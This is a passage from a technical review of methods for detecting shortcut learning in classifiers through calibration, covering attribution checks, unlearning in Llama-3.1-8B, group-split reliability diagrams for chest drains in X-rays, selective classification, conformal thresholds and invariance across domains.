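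Integrated gradients may also pick the wrong words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words that determined the label in part of the training data. The trained models were almost always right on new texts containing these words, while models trained on the original data were at chance, so the planted words must have driven the answers. For BERT on SST-2, integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranked the planted word first in 29% of cases, while a simpler method, the L2 norm of the gradient at the real input, did so in 99%. The choice of attribution method clearly matters, but the failure rate may not carry over to Bihani and Rayz's study, because they used the norm of the integrated gradients and the top three words, whereas Bastings and colleagues summed each word's integrated gradients with their signs.

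The most serious omission in Bihani and Rayz's study is a test on data where the flagged words stop predicting the label. They show some errors that look like shortcut use, such as a model classifying a story about US relations with "oil-rich" Venezuela as business instead of world news. But a few selected errors can't show how often a model relies on such words.

Du and colleagues tested their BERT model for checking claims against evidence on a set in which the telltale words appear with both labels. It was right on only 54.0% of that set, compared with 85.1% of ordinary examples. That drop is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the flags alone. Calibration studies can also include such data. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited seven language models, partly for calibration, on five benchmarks. One of these, HANS, is a set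 of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on superficial patterns such as word overlap.

### Llama before and after unlearning

Unlearning means removing what a trained model learned from particular data without retraining it from scratch. Shukla and Modi studied it in Llama-3.1-8B using TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. They fine-tuned the model on the full set, then applied four unlearning methods to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. For comparison, they trained another model without that data. They measured confidence on multiple-choice questions with four options and checked the ten most influential words for each prediction.

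The table shows the results on the data the model was supposed to keep, as ECE / shortcut-cued share in %:

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.519 / 80.0 | 0.523 / 80.0 | 0.516 / 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned on everything | 0.040 / 85.0 | 0.040 / 85.0 | 0.039 / 85.0 |
| Never trained on the removed data | 0.047 / 87.5 | 0.032 / 92.5 | 0.038 / 90.0 |
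| Gradient ascent | 0.032 / 87.5 | 0.108 / 90.0 | 0.209 / 92.5 |
| Gradient difference | 0.026 / 85.0 | 0.100 / 87.5 | 0.133 / 92.5 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.029 / 85.0 | 0.083 / 90.0 | 0.101 / 92.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.033 / 85.0 | 0.046 / 87.5 | 0.052 / 92.5 |

Shukla and Modi conclude that unlearned models stay well calibrated while relying more on shortcuts, but in the table these two results mostly don't occur together. With 1% of the data removed, the ECE stays at or below 0.04, but the shortcut-cued share rises for only one method, by 2.5 points. With 10% removed, the share rises by 7.5 points for every method, but the ECE is at least 0.10 for three of them. Only direct preference optimization has both a fairly low ECE and a clear rise in the share, and its accuracy on these questions fell from 69% to 48%.

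The rise may also be noise. Every shortcut-cued share in the study is a multiple of 2.5%, so each probably comes from only 40 questions. An increase from 85% to 92.5% would then be a difference of three questions. Even if both shares came from the same 40 questions and only three answers changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. The four methods agree, but they aren't independent confirmations because they all start from the same model and may share the same questions.

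The share is also higher in the model that never saw the removed data (87.5% to 92.5%) than in the fully fine-tuned model (85%), so the rise is not specific to unlearning. On the removed data itself, the share fell from 87.5% to 82.5% for all four methods when 1% of the data was removed, and rose when 5% or 10% was removed.

The high shares are hard to interpret because the method also flagged 80% of the model's predictions before fine-tuning. At that point the model had no information about the fictitious authors and answered about 26% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on everything raised the flagged share by five points, or two questions out of 40. A high baseline is likely because the method checks ten words. If only 15% of the words in a question were on the list, ten random words would include at least one listed word 80% of the time.

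The lists of associated words are doubtful too. Shukla and Modi shuffled the answer options at random and used the position of the correct option as the label. A word in the question can then be associated with the label "A" only by chance, so it can't help the model choose A on newly shuffled questions. The flagged words in their examples are "been", "does", "about", "in" and "for", common words of the kind LMI ranks high.

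Shukla and Modi say that the shortcut-cued share is partial evidence, useful for comparing models but not as an absolute measure. They report that the order of the models stayed the same when they varied the thresholds, and list the lack of a robustness test as a limitation. Their study shows that ECE can change a lot while the flagged share changes little. Fine-tuning cut the ECE from about 0.52 to 0.04, and the share went from 80% to 85%. Together with the AG News results, this shows that a low ECE doesn't mean a model ignores words associated with the label. Neither study shows how many of those words are shortcuts, or that better-calibrated models use more of them.

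## Splitting the plots by the suspected shortcut

A developer who can name the suspected shortcut can test for it more directly than with a list of flagged words, by plotting examples that contain the cue separately from those that don't. This reveals errors that cancel out in a pooled plot.

### Labelling the cue and balancing the test set

The developer records whether the cue is present in each test example, selects equal numbers of the four combinations of cue and label, then draws a histogram and a reliability diagram for each group. In the invented X-ray example, the 1,000 matched images contain 450 collapsed lungs with a drain and 50 without, and 50 healthy lungs with a drain and 450 without. A balanced set can use only 50 images of each combination, or 200 in total. Keeping all 1,000 and weighting the four combinations equally gives the same plots on average, but the 50 images in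 each rare combination still limit the precision.

Mistakes in the cue labels mix the groups, which hides part of the effect. Model A, which relies only on the drain, gives a collapsed lung a probability of 0.9 when a drain is present and 0.1 when it isn't. If a random 20% of the cue labels in a balanced set are wrong, the difference between the two groups' mean probabilities shrinks from 0.8 to 0.48.

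Kina and Petersen had drain labels for only part of CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, so they trained a second network to detect drains. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.84 on 60 balanced images. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. Kina and Petersen then kept only the images with very high or very low drain scores. This reduces labelling errors, but it probably favours images where the drain is easy to see.

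Automatic labels need checking by eye. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) used hand-made drain labels for images with a collapsed lung and a detector's labels for the rest. Three of the five images inspected were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but the detector also labelled 46% of the test images without a collapsed lung as having a drain, which seems high. Errors that affect only one class are a particular problem because they can create or hide a link between the cue and the class.

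### Which probability to plot

With two classes, the group plots should show the probability of the positive class. In a balanced set, half the images in each group show a collapsed lung. Model A therefore overestimates the risk by 0.4 in images with a drain and underestimates it by 0.4 in images without one. A plot of confidence against accuracy does not show this difference, because A's confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.5 in both groups.

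Kina and Petersen call such a model overconfident with a drain and underconfident without one, but they mean its predicted risk of disease. *V-ECE* (2026) uses the same definition as this report has so far, calling a two-class model overconfident where the class it favours is less likely than predicted. By that definition, A is overconfident in both groups. Below, "risk gap" means the mean predicted probability of the positive class minus the share of positives.

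### Splitting by presence of the cue

The table gives the risk gaps of the three earlier models. Model B uses only the lung outline, and model C combines the outline and the drain optimally for the matched data.

| Model | Matched, drain | Matched, no drain | Balanced, drain | Balanced, no drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drain only) | 0 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| B (outline only) | −0.14 | +0.14 | 0 | 0 |
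| C (both) | 0 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.24 |

On matched data, the two models that use the drain look perfectly calibrated, because training calibrates them to the prevalence in each group. On balanced data they have opposite gaps, and B has none. The size of the gap depends on both the model and its training data. If 75% of the training images with a drain show a collapsed lung, a model that relies only on the drain will have a risk gap of only +0.25 for images with a drain in the balanced data.

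Gaps like model B's on matched data also occur in practice. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) removed information about demographic groups from models' internal representations during training. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the difference between the two groups' risk gaps was 0.02 after ordinary training and 0.23 after training with the removal. A clear group gap on matched data can therefore mean that a model ignores the group.

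Pedersen and colleagues drew this kind of plot for real X-rays, using a simple classifier on top of MedCLIP, a medical image model. The classifier overestimated the risk of a collapsed lung in both groups, but slightly less when there was a drain. This small difference is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the test set was not balanced. In it, 14% of the images with a drain were labelled as showing a collapsed lung, compared with 7% of those without one. Unless the link between drains and collapsed lungs was much stronger in the training data, even heavy reliance on drains would have left only a small difference in calibration.

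The probabilities from such models don't have to cluster near 0 and 1 either. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that all but one of the models it tested ranked collapsed lungs better in images with drains, which suggests a shortcut. Yet two of the models with this pattern, CheXzero and MedCLIP, gave nearly every image a probability around 0.5.

### Splitting into aligned and conflicting cases

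Sorting examples by whether the cue points to the true label reveals model A's shortcut even on matched data, as in the earlier table. But this split uses the true label, so a rare class can produce similar gaps even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut.

Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and drains appear in half of the ill patients and a tenth of the healthy ones. A model that ignores drains correctly classifies 60% of the ill patients and 98% of the healthy ones. It gives a probability of illness of 0.77 when it predicts illness and 0.04 otherwise, so it is calibrated overall. The model makes most of its errors on ill patients, who make up 36% of the conflicting cases but only 6% of the aligned ones. Its accuracy is therefore 84% on conflicting cases and 96% on aligned ones. Its average confidence is 0.07 above its accuracy on conflicting cases and 0.01 below it on aligned ones.

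The control compares the mean predicted probability across groups within the same true label. In this example, ill patients average 0.48 whether or not they have a drain, and healthy patients average 0.06, so the drain's apparent effect disappears. Among collapsed lungs, model A averages 0.90 with a drain and 0.10 without, model C averages 0.94 with a drain and 0.45 without, and model B averages 0.82 in both groups.

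The comparison must be between images with the same label. On matched data, model B averages 0.76 over all images with a drain and 0.24 over all images without one, only because more of the first group are ill. Removing such a difference would cause many errors. Parikh and colleagues show that if a model predicts illness equally often in two groups, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. With prevalences of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is at least 80 percentage points.

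The comparison holds the label fixed, so it doesn't depend on how common the disease is in each group. It works on matched data as well as balanced data, as long as the rare combinations contain enough cases.

Liu and colleagues prove that if prevalence differs between the groups and the label isn't perfectly predictable, a model whose loss is close to the optimum must give the groups different mean scores within the same label. Their summary measure, the separation gap, weights each combination of group and label by its size, so it can look small when the conflicting cases are rare. For model A it is 0.14, although the mean scores differ by 0.8. The difference in mean scores is easier to interpret.

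A difference in scores within one label can also arise without a shortcut. If patients with drains tend to have larger collapses, a model that uses only the lung will give them higher scores. Parikh and colleagues warn that forcing the scores to match in such a case would hide a real medical difference. Comparing patients with collapses of similar size would distinguish this effect from a shortcut.

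### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Kina and Petersen applied the split by presence to real X-rays, with a 75% association in training and balanced test sets of 100 images. The opposite risk gaps described earlier came from a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained image model.

They also measured AUROC separately on aligned and conflicting cases. The conflicting AUROC is how often a collapsed lung without a drain gets a higher score than a healthy lung with one, so a model that relies mostly on drains scores below 0.5. The table shows this before and after they recalibrated each group to a common prevalence. Its first row gives the result described earlier. They trained DenseNet in full and added a small classifier to the pretrained models MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight.

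| Model and dataset | Aligned / conflicting, before | Aligned / conflicting, after |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.90 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.89 |

A model that has learned almost nothing but drains would look like the first row, but so would a model that used both cues optimally. Suppose the lung alone gives the second model an AUROC of 0.73 with bell-shaped scores, and the drain adds independent evidence from a 75% association. Its AUROC would then be about 0.99 on aligned cases and 0.12 on conflicting ones. An AUROC far below 0.5 on conflicting cases can therefore come from weak evidence about the lung combined with ordinary use of the drain.

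Kina and Petersen also turned the comparison within labels into a training penalty, which grows when the groups' mean scores differ among ill patients or among healthy ones. For the DenseNet on CheXpert, the penalty worked better than the other methods they applied during training, but recalibrating the ordinary network afterwards gave the best result. Their measure of success, the harmonic mean of the aligned and conflicting AUROC, rose from 0.37 to 0.73. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data, a common alternative, reached 0.56.

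### Why recalibrating each group works

The repair removes what the model has learned about prevalence in each group and keeps its evidence from within the group. If a group has prevalence π and the common target is π*, the formula for converting a probability r is:

new r = (π*/π) · r / [ (π*/π) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) · (1 − r) ]

Suppose the two classes are equally common overall, so that the prevalence is 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without, and the target is 0.5. For a model that knows only the drain, the calculation is:

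- With a drain, r = 0.75. The terms are (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5 and (0.5/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5, so the new probability is 0.5.
- Without a drain, r = 0.25. The terms are (0.5/0.25) × 0.25 = 0.5 and (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 = 0.5, so the new probability is again 0.5.

The formula divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for patients without one, so a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 with a drain and 0.96 without. This changes how patients rank across the two groups but not within each group. The choice of target doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number.

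With the invented models' prevalences of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula turns C into B. C's probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 in the drain group become 0.9 and 0.1, as do its probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 in the other group. Its AUROC falls from 0.995 to 0.90 on aligned cases and rises from 0.41 to 0.90 on conflicting ones. After the same repair, Model A gives every image a probability of 0.5, because it has no information besides the shortcut. The repair can therefore show whether a model has learned anything else. Kina and Petersen's DenseNet had learned more than the shortcut, since it still reached 0.73.

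The formula assumes that the scores in each group already match that group's prevalence. Model B's scores don't, so applying the formula to them would reverse the shortcut, giving an AUROC of 0.41 on aligned cases and 0.995 on conflicting ones. Kina and Petersen avoid this assumption by fitting a new calibration curve in each group, weighting the validation cases so that both classes count equally. But after the repair, the two pretrained models ranked conflicting cases better than aligned ones. The reason is unclear, though the small test sets could account for much of the difference.

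The repair depends on knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and a mistake can cause a large error. With prevalences of 0.75 and 0.25, the repair should change a probability of 0.5 to 0.25 for a patient with a drain, but would change it to 0.75 if the drain were missed.

### What small groups can show

Splitting a balanced test set of 100 images leaves 50 in each group. Five equal bins would then hold 10 images each, and the standard error of a share near 0.5 would be 0.16. The shape of such a diagram therefore means little, and a difference of 0.2 between neighbouring bins could easily arise by chance.

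The risk gap for a whole group is much more precise. The share of positives is exactly 0.5 by design, so only the mean score is uncertain. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is about 0.04, and a risk gap of 0.25 would be easy to detect. With small groups, it makes sense to report the risk gap first and treat the diagram as an illustration.

With only 25 ill and 25 healthy patients, an AUROC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. Averaging over ten training runs doesn't reduce that error if all the runs use the same test images. The DenseNet's drop from 0.995 to 0.23 is far too large to be chance, but MedImageInsight's 0.73 and 0.89 after recalibration differ by only about two standard errors.

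Rare positives cause the same problem in large datasets. In one of Pedersen and colleagues' comparisons, the group of images from one X-ray machine looked the worst calibrated, but it contained only four collapsed lungs in about 11,000 images. With so few positives, moving one to another bin can greatly change the curve.

Small groups also tend to have inflated ECE values, as explained earlier. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, give a formula for the size of this bias. If the true error is zero and the estimate has standard error σ, the average absolute error is:

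σ · √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With a standard error of 0.16, a perfectly calibrated bin would appear to be off by about 0.13 on average. With 100 times as many images, it would appear to be off by about 0.013.

The correction that removed the most bias in Sadatsafavi and colleagues' tests assumes that the true error curve is a scaled-down copy of the observed one. It finds the scale at which noise would raise the average error to the observed value. If noise alone could produce an average error that large, the corrected error is zero.

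### Abstaining at low confidence

Some systems answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold and pass the other cases to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this approach on five datasets with known shortcuts in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy rose less or fell. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is the presence of negation words, answering only the most confident half of the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

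On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose. The classifier was wrong more often in that group when it was more confident, so the group's reliability diagram would slope downward instead of upward.

A simple model shows how this happens. Give each answer a margin, which is its confidence on a log-odds scale, with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 in one group and −0.25 in the other. The system answers only when the size of the margin reaches the threshold:

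| Threshold | Accuracy, centre +1 | Accuracy, centre −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 40% |
| 1 | 96% | 32% |
| 2 | 99% | 23% |

Jones and colleagues prove that when margins follow a symmetric distribution from a broad bell-like family, abstaining raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. They also compare each model with a reference that has the same numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold, distributed randomly across the groups. If two groups' margins have the same bell-like shape but one is shifted towards errors, the worse group always does at least as badly as under this reference. This can happen without a shortcut, so a gap that widens with abstention shows only that the model is less accurate for one group. When they trained models to minimise the worst group's loss, abstaining improved accuracy in every group.

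A shortcut can also lower a model's confidence on conflicting cases. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested models that classify a picture by comparing it with text descriptions, without further training. They measured confidence as the difference between the two highest class scores. When the models answered about 80% of the Waterbirds images, the share they answered in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points lower.

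The confidence score tended to be lower when bird and background disagreed, even among correct answers. Replacing the background with one of the other type changed the score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as replacing it with another of the same type. Using the highest class score alone reduced the gaps between groups in how often they got an answer, to 4–6 points, but errors rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, NICO++, the same change raised the error in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. Low confidence on conflicting cases can therefore also be a sign of a shortcut, which someone looking only for overconfidence would miss.

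### Thresholds for each group

The earlier Waterbirds result on conformal prediction, in which label sets included the right answer for 89% of all images but 51% of waterbirds on land, also came from applying one threshold to different groups. Octadion and colleagues set a separate threshold for each combination of bird and background. A new image's true label is unknown, so their method pairs each candidate label with the image's background, which must be known, and uses the threshold for that combination.

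Across five training methods, including some designed to reduce reliance on the background, coverage of the worst group varied by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold and by at most 2.4 with a separate threshold for each group. Good coverage in every group doesn't show that a model has stopped using the shortcut, because separate thresholds compensate for poor predictions by returning more labels. In the case that started at 51% coverage, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, out of a possible two.

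When the researchers predicted the background from the image instead of using its true label, worst-group coverage changed by no more than 2 points in 30 of 34 combinations of model, dataset and training method. So if nobody has recorded the cue, a detector for it may be good enough.

### Group gaps without a proposed shortcut

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) found differences between groups even though no one had proposed a shortcut. They predicted how 4,591 Americans answered a five-level survey question about the expected impact of AI, and compared 12 groups defined by race and education. Their best model's label sets contained the true answer for 90.5% of people, close to the 90% target. But the gap in coverage between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points across test splits.

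A baseline with no input features had almost the same difference, 13.8 points. It gave everyone the same probabilities, so it couldn't have used a shortcut. Groups that answer a question differently will have different coverage when they all get the same prediction.

Much of the best model's 13.5-point gap between groups was probably noise, because picking the highest and lowest of 12 noisy numbers in each split exaggerates the difference. When Rafe and Das averaged each group's coverage over 100 random splits before comparing the groups, coverage ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3%, a difference of 5.6 points.

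Separate thresholds narrowed the range of these averages to 3.8 points but increased the average difference within a split to 14.7. Some groups had as few as 32 cases for setting a threshold, so their thresholds changed a lot from split to split. Rafe and Das then tried a weighted average of each group's own threshold and the shared one, giving the group's own threshold a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the group's number of cases. That weight was 39% for the smallest group and 88% for the largest. The average difference within a split fell to 13.3 points, almost the same as with one shared threshold.

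## Testing on data where the shortcut no longer holds

Splitting a test set by the suspected shortcut cue works only if the set contains enough cases where the cue points to the wrong class. If there are too few, the developer has to make some or collect new data. The new test set can omit the cue, balance it across classes, reverse its link to the classes, or come from a place where that link is probably different.

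### Building the test

The most direct method is to remove the cue and run the model on the same examples again. For X-rays this means painting over the drain, and for coloured digits it means converting the images to greyscale.

Removing a cue from an image often damages other information too. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy image classifiers kept when images lost their texture or shape. A standard ResNet kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when the researchers cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

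But shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, estimated how much each change reduced the differences between classes, using image measurements that didn't depend on the tested networks. At equal levels of damage, all five networks of this type lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorted shapes, which suggests they relied more on texture. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffling with a smooth distortion, so matching the damage may not explain the whole reversal. Either way, a drop in accuracy after removing a cue needs a control. For a drain, the developer could paint over an equally large patch elsewhere in the image and measure how much accuracy drops.

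A language model can make the edits in text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested BERT and RoBERTa on sentence pairs from MNLI. A language model rewrote each example to remove a cue, such as a negation, with as few changes as possible. A short program checked that the cue was gone, and a different language model checked that the correct label hadn't changed. *UNMASK* then compared the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue before and after the edit.

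BERT used nine of the ten cues that correlated with a label in the data, and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although this pattern raised the odds of its label tenfold.

Unlike Bihani and Rayz's flags, the test also doesn't count genuine evidence as a shortcut. On two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava removed words that express sentiment while keeping the opinion the same, and BERT's probabilities changed by less than 0.01 on average. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can also change other properties of the text, and the procedure removes cues together when they co-occur, so the measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of each cue.

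Balancing the test images keeps the cue but breaks its link with the label. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* that networks trained on coloured digits did much worse on balanced images, as Nam and colleagues also found. Accuracy was above 95% whenever the training and test images had the same link between colour and label, however strong that link was.

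Testing on a series of sets reveals more than testing on a single reversed set. *FAIRM* (2024) puts a shaded frame around each digit and tests models on data in which the shade indicates the right label in 80%, 50% and 20% of cases. A model that ignores the frame has the same error rate on all three sets, while a model that relies on it makes more errors as the percentage falls.

Data from another site test the model under real conditions, but the developer doesn't control what changes, and a new scanner alone can produce a gap between the two sites' results. Labelling a small sample first is worthwhile because it shows how often the cue accompanies the label at the new site.

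### A worked example with shape and colour

Suppose a classifier sorts digits into two equally common classes. A digit's shape indicates the correct class in 75% of images, and its colour does so in 90% of the training images. Given the class, the two features are independent.

The best classifier for these training data adds up the evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Shape contributes ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 and colour contributes ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. When they agree, the total is 3.30, which the sigmoid function turns into a confidence of 0.964. When they differ, the classifier follows colour, and the total of 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10 gives a confidence of 0.75. The histogram therefore always has two bars:

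| Colour is right in | Bar at 0.964: share of images | Bar at 0.964: accuracy | Bar at 0.75: share of images | Bar at 0.75: accuracy | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (matched) | 70% | 96.4% | 30% | 75% | 0.900 | 90% |
| 50% (balanced) | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0.857 | 50% |
| 10% (reversed) | 30% | 25% | 70% | 3.6% | 0.814 | 10% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on matched data, but its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.36 on balanced data and by 0.71 on reversed data. The gap grows because accuracy falls by 80 points from matched to reversed data, while mean confidence falls by less than 0.09. Someone who looked only at the histogram would see some images move from the higher bar to the lower one, and might take this for a slight loss of certainty.

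The accuracy of 10% is also informative because it is far below chance. Blur or noise can reduce a two-class model to chance accuracy, but usually not to 10%, which takes a feature that now predicts the wrong class.

A model that uses only shape gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 and is right 75% of the time on all three datasets, so its histogram and reliability diagram don't change. On matched data it looks like the worse model, because it is 15 points less accurate and no better calibrated.

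Removing the colour could make the two models look alike. If the first model treats a missing colour as no evidence, only the 1.10 from shape remains, so its confidence and accuracy are both 75%. The drop in accuracy from 90% is then the only sign of the shortcut. Jiang and colleagues point out that conflicting cues show which one the model follows, while removing a cue shows how much the model's performance depends on it.

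Real networks behave similarly. In the coloured-digit experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the reversed test set. A network given only grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%, respectively.

### Comparing curves between domains

A domain is a set of data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) give the example of patients to whom a classifier assigns a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the features behind the score relate differently to illness in the two hospitals, and the classifier may be relying on a shortcut. With equal numbers of these patients from each hospital, the pooled reliability diagram would show that 90% are ill, exactly matching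 the score.

Wald and colleagues call a classifier f invariant if, for every score p, the share of positives is the same in every domain e:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, domain e) is the same for all e

A classifier is invariant if, among the cases it gives a score of p, the share that are positive is the same in every domain. A classifier that is calibrated in every domain is therefore invariant, because this share always equals p. An invariant classifier may not be calibrated, but a single recalibration function can calibrate it in all the domains at once, without raising its squared error in any of them. If a classifier isn't invariant, correcting its scores for one hospital makes them wrong for another.

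Disagreement between the domains' curves is stronger evidence of a shortcut than their distance from the diagonal. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, note that a model overconfident by 0.1 in every domain is still invariant. Its curves all lie below the diagonal, but they coincide, and the usual causes of overconfidence are enough to explain them. Curves that lie close to the diagonal but on opposite sides of it are more suspicious.

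Yoshida and Naganuma measure disagreement by how much the ECE varies between domains, which works if the model is overconfident in all of them. Otherwise, this measure can miss a shortcut. Suppose a model uses only colour and is trained on equal amounts of data from two domains, where colour is right 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.85, so it is underconfident in the first domain and overconfident in the second, but its ECE is 0.05 in both and the variation is zero. Plotting both domains' curves on the same axes avoids this problem.

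The difference between two curves is also noisier than either curve. With 100 patients per hospital at a score of 0.9, the shares of 85% and 95% have standard errors of 0.036 and 0.022. The standard error of their difference is √(0.036² + 0.022²) = 0.042, so a difference of 0.10 is only about 2.4 standard errors. The comparison is reliable only for scores that occur often in both domains.

Differences in prevalence can separate the curves even if the model uses no shortcut. If only 20% of the digits in a new domain were positive, the shape-only model would still give a probability of 0.75 to images that look positive, but only 43% of those images would be positive. The developer should therefore adjust every domain to the same prevalence before comparing the curves, or compare mean scores within each true label.

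A model that gives every input the same prediction can pass the comparison if every domain has the same prevalence. Wald and colleagues studied a two-feature version of the coloured digits, much like the worked example, and found that training for calibration in both domains allowed the best shape-only classifier but also a constant one. Agreement between curves therefore counts in a model's favour only if the model is also reasonably accurate.

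*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) warns that the domains may also share the shortcut, which can then stay hidden. Adding more datasets doesn't necessarily help. In *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues give an example in which bird photographs from Spain may be too similar to those from Portugal to add anything new, while photographs from Iceland may differ.

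One recommendation is to choose new data from the sources on which the model is least certain on average. Choosing individual images by uncertainty tends to miss those that the model gets confidently wrong because of a shortcut. In the worked example, the average would identify the right source, because mean confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.81 when colour stops predicting the label. This method would fail for a model that uses only colour, because that model is equally confident on every source.

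### How many domains are enough

Under strict conditions, a model that is calibrated in every domain must ignore the shortcut. Wald and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier whose input features follow bell-shaped distributions within each class. They assume that class proportions and the distributions of the genuine features within each class are the same in every domain, while the means and spreads of the shortcut features vary.

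The classifier's score s, its weighted sum of the features, then also follows a bell curve within each class. If the curves are centred at +m and −m in a given domain, with variance v, and the prevalence is π, the log-odds that a case with score s is positive are:

log-odds = 2ms / v + ln( π / (1 − π) )

The classifier can be calibrated in every domain only if the ratio m / v is the same in all of them. The genuine features contribute the same amounts to m and v in each domain, but the shortcut features' contributions vary, so the ratio usually changes unless the shortcut features have zero weight.

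With few domains, the ratio can stay the same by coincidence. Suppose a classifier gives equal weight to one genuine feature and one shortcut feature, and the genuine feature contributes 1 to both m and v. In one domain the shortcut also contributes 1 to both, and the ratio is 2 / 2 = 1. In another it contributes 0.5 to both, and the ratio is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. The reliability curves in these two domains are identical, even though the classifier uses the shortcut. In a third domain, where the shortcut is reversed and contributes −1 to m and 1 to v, the ratio is 0 / 2 = 0 and the score carries no information.

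The theorem requires more than twice as many domains as shortcut features, so one shortcut feature needs at least three domains and ten need at least 21. It also assumes there are no special coincidences between the domains, which almost never occur if the domains' properties vary freely. Wald and colleagues think the theorem motivates their methods but doesn't fully justify them, because it covers only linear models and unlimited data. Few developers of image classifiers could count the shortcut features, and even fewer could collect the required number of domains.

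### Evidence from trained models

Measuring calibration on each training domain works well on Colored MNIST, even with only two domains. Wald and colleagues trained 300 networks with three methods and various settings, then averaged each network's ECE on held-out data from the two domains. Colour usually predicted the right label in both domains, but more reliably in one than in the other. The correlation between average ECE and accuracy on data with the colour link reversed was −0.92, so this difference in reliability was enough to detect the shortcut from calibration.

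Wald and colleagues also used average ECE to choose a model. The network with the best accuracy on the training domains scored 85.4% there and 11.0% on the reversed data, close to the 85% and 10% that a rule using only colour would score. Choosing the network with the lowest average ECE, among those that reached a modest accuracy, gave about 65% on the reversed data. This failed if they required more than 75% accuracy on the training domains, the most that shape alone can provide. They recalibrated every network before comparing them, so that ordinary overconfidence didn't count against any network.

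Choosing models by matched accuracy causes the same problem on other data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models tuned for accuracy on validation data that contained the shortcut had a worst-group accuracy below 10% in several cases.

The results on real data are less clear. WILDS is a collection of datasets with natural differences between domains. Wald and colleagues compared ordinary training with three additions: recalibration on the pooled data, recalibration that minimises the error in the worst domain, and further training with a penalty on calibration error in each domain. The table gives accuracy in percent:

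| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Pooled recalibration | Worst-domain recalibration | Calibration penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17: tumour images from a new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images, worst region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, average over groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

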